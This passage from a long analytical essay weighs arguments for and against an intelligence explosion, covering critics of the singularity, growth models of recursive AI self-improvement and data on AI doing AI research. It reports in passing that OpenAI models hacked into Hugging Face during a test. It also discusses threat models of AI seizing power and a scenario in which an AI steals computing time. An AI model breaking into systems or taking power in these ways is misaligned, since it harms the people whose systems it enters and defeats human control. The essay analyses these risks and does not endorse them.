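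He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The fourth reason depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Chess programs also went from losing to the world champion to beating every human player while their ratings rose linearly. Thorstad invites believers in the singularity to propose a better measure, and they should, since "hyperbolic growth in intelligence" means little without a unit. But people who fear a very capable machine are worried about what it could do, and that worry doesn't require intelligence to grow along a particular curve.

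Thorstad also examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design another at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers's evidence was that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

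Thorstad replies that a single example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, can't show that the thesis would hold through many generations of machines. He also objects that the example treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing, when plenty of people more intelligent than Turing could not have done his work. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support.

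In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If the AI does the designing, and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. He thought history supported this, because computing capacity had doubled about every eighteen months while people put in roughly constant effort.

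According to Thorstad, Bostrom was wrong to equate computing capacity with intelligence and to assume that research effort had been constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as the possibility of training an AI on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad thinks these are plausible ways to improve a system but no reason to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. Companies have since trained models on vast amounts of text, and the resulting gains were large but came over several years.

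The eighteenfold increase in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. If the chips had done the research themselves and supplied twice the effort every time their capacity doubled, progress would have sped up. Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

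Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his other point, that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double the useful research it can do. People can measure whether this is true of AI research, but in 2024 AI systems had not yet done much research to measure. He has shown that the philosophical arguments for an explosion are weak, which is a good reason to look for better evidence.

### Which fears survive

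If Thorstad is right, some practical hopes become less realistic. He gives the example of people considering having their brains frozen or scanned in the hope of becoming digital minds. The longer they have to wait for the technology, the more likely the company storing them is to go out of business. The procedure also kills anyone who is still alive when it is done.

The case for misaligned AGI is weakened less. The claim that one system could get far ahead of everyone else becomes much weaker, but orthogonality and instrumental convergence survive. So do arguments like Carlsmith's, which Thorstad commends people for developing, though he thinks those who make them have more to prove.

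Anyone who argues that AI could gain control while rival projects and the public have time to react must explain how. Christiano answers that AI systems, as a group, could overtake people. They must also show that fairly ordinary powers, such as hacking or access to money, would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough, and he doesn't think Carlsmith has made the case. This objection is his most serious challenge to accounts in which AI seizes power, but it has less force against *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people hand the power over.

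Finally, Thorstad argues that a slower and more distant threat gives people less reason to act now, since safety methods for today's systems may not work on later ones. This argument is weaker now, because it assumes that dangerous AI is a long way off unless there is an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face only two years after his paper came out, and their ability to do so can be explained without assuming an explosion.

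### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a narrower objection in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They also argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

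Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake: as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. This is much like Thorstad's fishing pond, except that Allen and Greaves applied it mainly to the study of the brain. They also said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that laws like it "will work until they don't". In extracts that appear in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

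In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides at length, reports that he compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he thought the same was true of technology as a whole and individual research projects. The comparison makes his law seem better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the way its molecules move, whereas Kurzweil has no comparable derivation and relies on the trend having continued so far.

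Kurzweil also argued again from the small size of the genome, concluding that the brain must repeat the same designs many times, with about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a blog post on the exchange, observes that copying a brain without understanding it appeals more to pessimists, who expect that understanding to take a long time.

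Both sides expected brain science to matter more than it did. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Companies instead took the third route, building AI from scratch, and borrowed only loosely from neuroscience. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, while scientists are still far from fully understanding the brain. The complexity brake may well be real, but it slowed a route that AI developers did not take.

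Kurzweil was more accurate about how capable AI would become than about where its methods would come from. This is relevant to critics who rely on bottlenecks, because a bottleneck only holds back progress if nobody finds a way round it. The complexity brake is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans with machines than for AI. Engineers can build an AI without knowing how neurons represent a thought, but they could hardly use nanobots to extend someone's thinking without knowing a good deal about it.

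### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He claims that such a technology changes the world in stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and early adopters try these out. Then organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, which takes decades.

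His main example is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They took forty years to work out that electricity could go wherever they needed it, which let them rearrange the whole building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan sees the same thing beginning in software. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, so AI that wrote code instantly would make the whole job go only one and a half times as fast. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. AI agents are also less reliable than their scores suggest. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail at random on any task. A company can safely automate work only with the first kind. Narayanan's team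 found that over about two years, agents' accuracy rose dramatically but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

A second part of the argument separates intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan says that someone from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent because they have more knowledge and better tools, though modern brains are no better. He sees AI as another tool, so he thinks the important contest is between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and that people can win it.

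This is also why Narayanan finds superintelligence an unhelpful idea. New treatments need clinical trials, which often take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, yet commentators often assume that once AI can improve itself, it will soon be superintelligent and then cure cancer. Some problems can't be solved at any level of intelligence. No machine will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because weather is chaotic. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit of how well they can be done.

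The argument about tools is weaker than the one about clinical trials. People who work with AI will outperform AI alone only while they have something to add. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner contributes very little. Narayanan's argument holds only if most work differs from chess in this respect.

In July 2026, Narayanan named creativity as one of the main barriers to humanlike AI. He said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the moments of insight behind great discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By autumn, AI had produced hundreds of new mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had also predicted that AI would improve fastest where a computer can check the answers, and mathematics fits that description well. But it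 is hard to see how anyone could find such a proof without some kind of creativity. The results also suggest that, at least in mathematics, people were far from the limit of what is possible.

His claims about diffusion hold up much better. A mathematical proof doesn't shorten a clinical trial or reorganise a hospital. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were puzzled that interest in their view rose after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, because their view had never depended on any one product. By the same reasoning, one very good model does not refute it. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test. They admit that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

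Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about danger than about jobs. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the harm didn't depend on businesses reorganising to use the models. AI companies are also the first to use their own systems. One critic accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas, and wants governments to restrict what companies release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reply that society should instead become more resilient to attacks. That may be good policy, but by recommending it they concede that slow diffusion isn't enough to deal with the risks.

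Narayanan says that if AI systems own firms and hire and fire people, the result is a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems are aligned. Kulveit and colleagues, who are among the people he disagrees with, fear much the same thing. But Narayanan thinks people can refuse to let it happen, while Kulveit and colleagues describe economic pressures that would make refusal difficult.

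He also allows for one exception to his whole framework, a discontinuity such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect one soon, and *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay that found AI agents still unable to do open-ended AI research. But the exception means his disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about facts that should become clearer within a few years.

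### Prophecy, ideology and history

Other critics ask why people find these ideas so attractive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a thrilling punchline. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil had adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and believers receive new, purified bodies. Apocalypses usually involve destruction as well as paradise, so the comparison also fits those who expect AI to end the world.

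Kurzweil's life makes the comparison tempting. His father died of a heart attack at 57, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss. He has described a person as a "mind file" without a backup and expects technology to bring his father back.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a political version of this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share an ideology that has roots in twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build AGI. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both draw attention and money away from people AI already harms.

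The historical record supports part of this. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson belonged to the same circle in the 1990s, and Kurzweil shared a conference with Yudkowsky's institute for years. But Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, more than twenty years before the Extropians existed. A single label also hides that some members of the "bundle" are trying to stop what others are building.

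Where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' orbits because he believed God had arranged them geometrically, and the laws he found were correct. Likewise, how much computing $1,000 bought in 1950 doesn't depend on Kurzweil's grief.

Motives still help identify which claims need checking. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, so someone with his hopes has a reason to prefer early dates. This matters much more for his prediction that superhuman machines will be "transcendent servants" than for his chart of computers, because anyone can look up what old machines cost and how fast they ran, but he has no comparable evidence for the prediction. People who have spent their careers warning of catastrophe may be too quick to see each new incident as confirmation, and their critics also have reputations to protect.

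When Sam Altman announces that the singularity has arrived, he is also telling investors that OpenAI's products are powerful. OpenAI had much less to gain from disclosing that its models had hacked another firm, so the disclosure is better evidence of what AI can do than his announcement.

Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on engineering grounds. They argue that engineers can test a system properly if they know what it is for, but that nobody can specify all the conditions in which a system meant to do everything should work. They conclude that developers should build systems with a defined purpose. Many people who fear misaligned AGI would agree, though Gebru and Torres think those people are part of the problem.

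Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about history can be mistaken for disputes about technology. This debate is an example, because its participants compare AI with different precedents. Kurzweil places AI in a sequence that runs from the first cells to the microchip, so he expects acceleration. Yudkowsky compares it with the evolution of human beings, which went badly for many other species. Narayanan and Kapoor choose electricity and expect decades of adjustment. Even Thorstad's low starting probability depends on the precedent chosen, since an intelligence explosion looks extraordinary next to drug research but less so next to the growth of the world economy since the invention of farming.

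Facts about current models cannot show which precedent is right, but the precedents lead to different predictions. Electricity never did research into electricity, so if AI systems come to speed up AI research as a whole, the comparison with electricity will fail in the respect that matters most to both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

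## Whether self-improvement would run away

AI systems could speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how far such a process would go. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own AI in isolation until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to improve together, by trading with one another and copying what worked, so that none would get far ahead. Neither persuaded the other, and they had no agreed way to measure how much one improvement in AI would help produce the next.

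### Returns on reinvested thinking

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the disagreement as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which can then do more thinking. The question is how much more thinking the AI gets back for each unit it invests.

He had long compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and now he added figures from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes. The level rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the slow breakdown of other atoms. If all of them had arrived immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a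 second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than two seconds. By this analogy, the speed of self-improvement would depend on how long each round takes as well as how much improvement it produces.

Yudkowsky described three ways self-improvement might go. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose a million units of work produce six units of improvement, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If an AI adds those six units to its work, for a total of 1,000,006, its improvement rises only from 6 to 6.000003. Millions of AIs as capable as John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one such AI.

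In an "intelligence combustion", the returns are just large enough to keep growth going, as they have been in the world economy. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and the rest of the economy would contribute far more to each AI than the AI contributed to itself. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the summary was fair. Growth could still be very fast in this scenario, since Hanson had predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

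The third possibility is the explosion, in which a machine gets large returns quickly. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that better brains don't seem to require exponentially more effort, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so economic history may understate what AI could do.

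Economic history is a good reason not to assume that AI will keep to the growth rates people have achieved. The argument from evolution is weaker. Yudkowsky himself called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified", and how easily natural selection improved brains is poor evidence of how easily anyone can improve a neural network. There was little other evidence in 2013, but economists have since begun to estimate the returns from the record of AI research.

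### The growth model

They usually start from the economist Charles Jones's model of research, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. More research effort, L, makes S rise faster, though doubling the effort may not double the pace. Ideas also get harder to find as S rises. In symbols, dS/dt is proportional to L^λ × S^(1−β), where λ measures the gain from more research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

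While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire them and buy equipment. Once AI does all of it, L depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with S gives

dS/dt = kS^(1+a), where a = λ − β and k is a constant.

The value a is the gain from having more AI researchers minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when a is above 0. If doubling the researchers doubles the pace, so that λ is 1, an a of 0.2 gives an r of 1.25, and an a of −0.2 gives an r of about 0.83.

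The table shows how many months each doubling of S takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling | a = 0.2 | a = 0 | a = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| All of them together | about 93 | no limit | no limit |

When a is 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to about 93 months, at which point S becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, corresponds to a = 1. When a is 0, growth is exponential. When a is −0.2, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

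Self-improvement can't produce infinite growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives ceilings on growth from power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do only so much computing per second, so growth that looks explosive must eventually slow.

Training time becomes a constraint earlier. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). If a is 0.2, S is about a thousand times its starting level by the time its doubling time falls to three months. To stay on the curve after that, each new model would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last, or training would have to get faster. But a thousandfold improvement is already enormous, so showing that S can't become infinite does little to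 rule out an intelligence explosion.

Progress that eventually slows can still start with a burst. Suppose progress becomes ten times faster on the day AI takes over all the research, so that the next doubling takes 1.2 months. Even if a is −0.2, the first year brings between six and seven doublings, and the second year more than three. Davidson and colleagues accept that a jump like this could count as an intelligence explosion even if progress never accelerated again, so an r below 1 does not necessarily rule one out.

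### What the estimates of r are worth

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in early 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion without any more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, extended their argument. Its central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier found values between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI.

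Those ranges include very different futures. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take about 31 months when r is 3.6 and about nine years when r is 1.2. When r is 0.4, the second doubling alone takes almost three years.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, measuring each rate as the logarithm of its yearly multiple. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But researchers disagree about how fast software has improved, so the table keeps the tripling of effort and varies the growth in software efficiency.

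| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it measures | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training, earlier estimate | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of training, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The figure for effort is also uncertain. The leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI has been adding that much effort, r is lower than the older data suggest, unless software progress has sped up to match.

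A deeper problem with using the past is that companies improved their software while also buying far more chips, so the added chips may explain some of the improvement. According to a summary, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues more generally that claims about an explosion rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would settle more than further curve-fitting.

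Given these uncertainties, the forecasts are best read as careful guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about 20% that ten years will. The authors got these figures by drawing values at random from ranges they had chosen. The range for how much the initial burst might speed up progress, for example, was 2 to 32 times.

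### Software, chip design and chip production

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chips and the factories that make them. They expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data they need. Chip design would come later because designers' knowledge often passes from master to apprentice, and chip production would come last because building a factory takes a great deal of physical work.

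| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, with the earlier loops running | Further improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip design | Many months to produce the new chips | 75% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | 100,000 times |

Robot production is the slowest of the three loops but the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the growth rate at least holds steady as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Chip design also has a good record, with about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research, though the expected figure is lower when only the amount of thinking grows. Software is the most doubtful of the three because new ideas get harder to find and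 there are no additional machines to help offset that.

The last column shows how much each loop could add to effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Using most of the Sun's energy would multiply the last figure by another billion. The estimates of acceleration leave out regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

Even if software improvement alone would fizzle, an explosion might still start years later and spread through factories and mines, with plenty of warning. In the comparison with Fermi's reactor, software improvements resemble the neutrons that arrive at once, and new factories resemble the late ones. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the software loop being strong enough to sustain an explosion by itself. Hanson's picture of a fast-growing economy is much closer to an explosion that uses all three loops, which would involve many firms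 and countries.

The production loop also has a milder form that works through the economy and doesn't need robots. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly already happening at individual AI companies, but construction and politics limit its speed. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects.

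### Chips to test the ideas on

An AI company that suddenly gained a million researchers would still have the same number of chips for testing their ideas. Such tests already take up most research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for the final training of its models.

If thinking and experiments each account for half of research effort, doubling the thinking while the experiments stay the same raises total effort by only about 41%. The software loop then accelerates only if r, which measures the return to increasing both inputs together, is above 2. If every idea needs its own large experiment, more thinking alone adds nothing.

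The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. Both are true, but some improvements may show their value only in very large models. The estimates in the table above suggest this, since training methods appear to have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, many of its best ideas might stop producing gains.

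Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, and got no clear answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare the results. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. Only the companies can do either, so for now outsiders can't tell whether the need for experiments would slow an intelligence explosion or stop it.

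### A million researchers at once

The growth model also assumes that any number of researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

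Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to become more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With a good enough simulator they could run many of the tests at once. He calls tools like this "parallelization technology" and considers three cases:

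- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the ordinary model still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology they serve, an explosion happens later.
- If they improve only enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't go on accelerating.

Two things limit how much AI research can happen at once. The steps in a training run have to happen in order, so more chips allow more runs but don't make each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work.

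AI researchers should find the second problem easier than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. They are also unlikely to leave and found a rival company. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, and individual AI researchers to get better at choosing what to work on, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same.

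Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects mainly to the forecasts of its timing, because none of the models includes the limit he describes and hardly anyone has tried to measure it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding where additional agents mostly duplicate work. Companies already run agents in large groups, so someone could do this now.

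### Learning from its own output

A language model can write more text in a day than a person could read in a lifetime, and companies can train the next model on it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this isn't self-improvement. A new model that learns to imitate the old one perfectly is the same as the old one. An imperfect imitation will be different, but nothing in the process makes it better.

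A model trained only on its predecessor's outputs may well be worse than its predecessor. Suppose a model gives a certain unusual but correct answer once in a thousand attempts, and its successor learns only from a thousand of its attempts. There is a 37% chance that the answer never appears among them, and if it doesn't, a successor that copies the sample exactly will never give it. Over many generations, such losses lead to model collapse.

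The remedy is a check that doesn't come from the model, such as an experiment, a measurement or a program that verifies proofs. The correction can be small. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and outside data, and the remaining error shrinks each time by the share of outside data. If that share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 generations, when outside data make up just 1% of the mixture. Zenil and colleagues say this corrects an earlier formulation, which required the share to stay above some fixed level.

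This is a strong objection to a machine that improves by training on its own output, but not to the way companies now develop AI. They train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research is checkable too, because researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing. Zenil and colleagues accept that leading systems have moved beyond pure imitation of text. They conclude that when ideas become easy to produce, the means of testing them become scarce, so the shortage of chips for experiments matters here too.

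The need for outside checks also affects which abilities would improve. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in "narrow" abilities such as software and mathematics, where checking is easy, than in "broad" ones that matter for the whole economy. AI might become very good at making AI train faster while its judgement about people or politics improved slowly. Even the narrow acceleration could be short-lived. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already achieves half of the speed the hardware allows, better code can at most double that speed.

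### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The growth model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with something researchers can measure. Progress accelerates without further growth in chips or staff if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software.

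They take the first number to be about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, and find that doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points. Each additional point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

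The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback is getting stronger.

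This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, 9% per point is already enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, and the loop is too weak even with the higher r.

An average can also hide a recent change. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 2% and each of the last eight by 17%, the total gain would still be roughly fourfold, but the loop would have crossed the threshold halfway through. The authors think the effect has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is good evidence that self-improvement has not been running away since 2025, but much weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

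The pace of progress alone would not show whether self-improvement would run away. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Burtsev (2026) distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. He multiplies the boost that better AI gives to research by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next model, then divides the result by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so research can be very fast while the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

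### Between the smooth curve and the sudden jump

AI could become superintelligent even if the ratio never passes 1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four routes: scaling up existing methods, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once. Shane Legg, a co-author, argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether to solve friendliness first.

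Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper, spending rises 2.5 times and software becomes three times more efficient. Ten more years of this would multiply it by ten billion, even without a runaway loop. As with Kurzweil's charts, it is unclear how much ability that compute would produce. They think recursive improvement could make growth faster than exponential for a while, before obstacles slow it and the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows how far growth would get before it slowed. They do not rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating, in which case they think a series of upheavals might be a better picture than one great change when AGI arrives.

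Kurzweil's forecast looks quite different. On the curve he fitted to past computers, the growth rate takes about 57 years to double. In the growth model with a at 0.2, it doubles in just under four years, then again in less than two. The model produces a curve shaped like Kurzweil's only if a is exactly 0 and some outside factor, such as spending on chips, keeps growing exponentially. If returns are even slightly better than that, his curve rises too slowly, and if they are worse, it will eventually rise too fast.

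The need for development cycles is a separate reason to doubt the sudden jump that early writers on alignment feared. Burtsev shows that when improvements have to pass through a development cycle, each one's effect can grow by at most his ratio per cycle, however many researchers are at work. With a ratio of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the effect can grow about fivefold in a year. That would be extraordinary, but people would have time to notice. A jump within days would need a much higher ratio or a much shorter cycle.

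Yudkowsky's scenario has the shorter cycle because his machine rewrites itself directly. Today's companies can also change a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, by adjusting it further or giving it better tools. The case for a jump therefore depends on whether such quick changes can keep producing large gains, or whether those gains soon run out with each new model. Experience so far suggests that they run out, but almost all of it comes from research that people directed.

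Burtsev also shows that several research groups can pass the threshold together even if none of them passes it alone. For example, an improvement at either of two companies might lead to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at the other, which copies its methods or hires its staff. Neither company would run away alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two together would, because the total is 1.1. This would fit Yudkowsky's expectation of an explosion and Hanson's expectation that growth would come from many projects copying one another.

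In that situation, a company that kept its discoveries secret would slow its rivals, but it would also slow itself, because it could no longer build on their responses. Once a company's own figure rises above 1, it could pull ahead without anyone's help, and secrecy would no longer stop its progress from feeding on itself.

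## What is known about AI doing AI research

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement in 2008, neither could point to an AI system that did AI research. Companies now delegate much of their research to such systems, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on it. The figures cover how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes, how much faster people work with it and how much faster new models improve. Only the pace of improvement bears directly on whether an intelligence explosion is coming, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

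### Code and completed tasks

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The company counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

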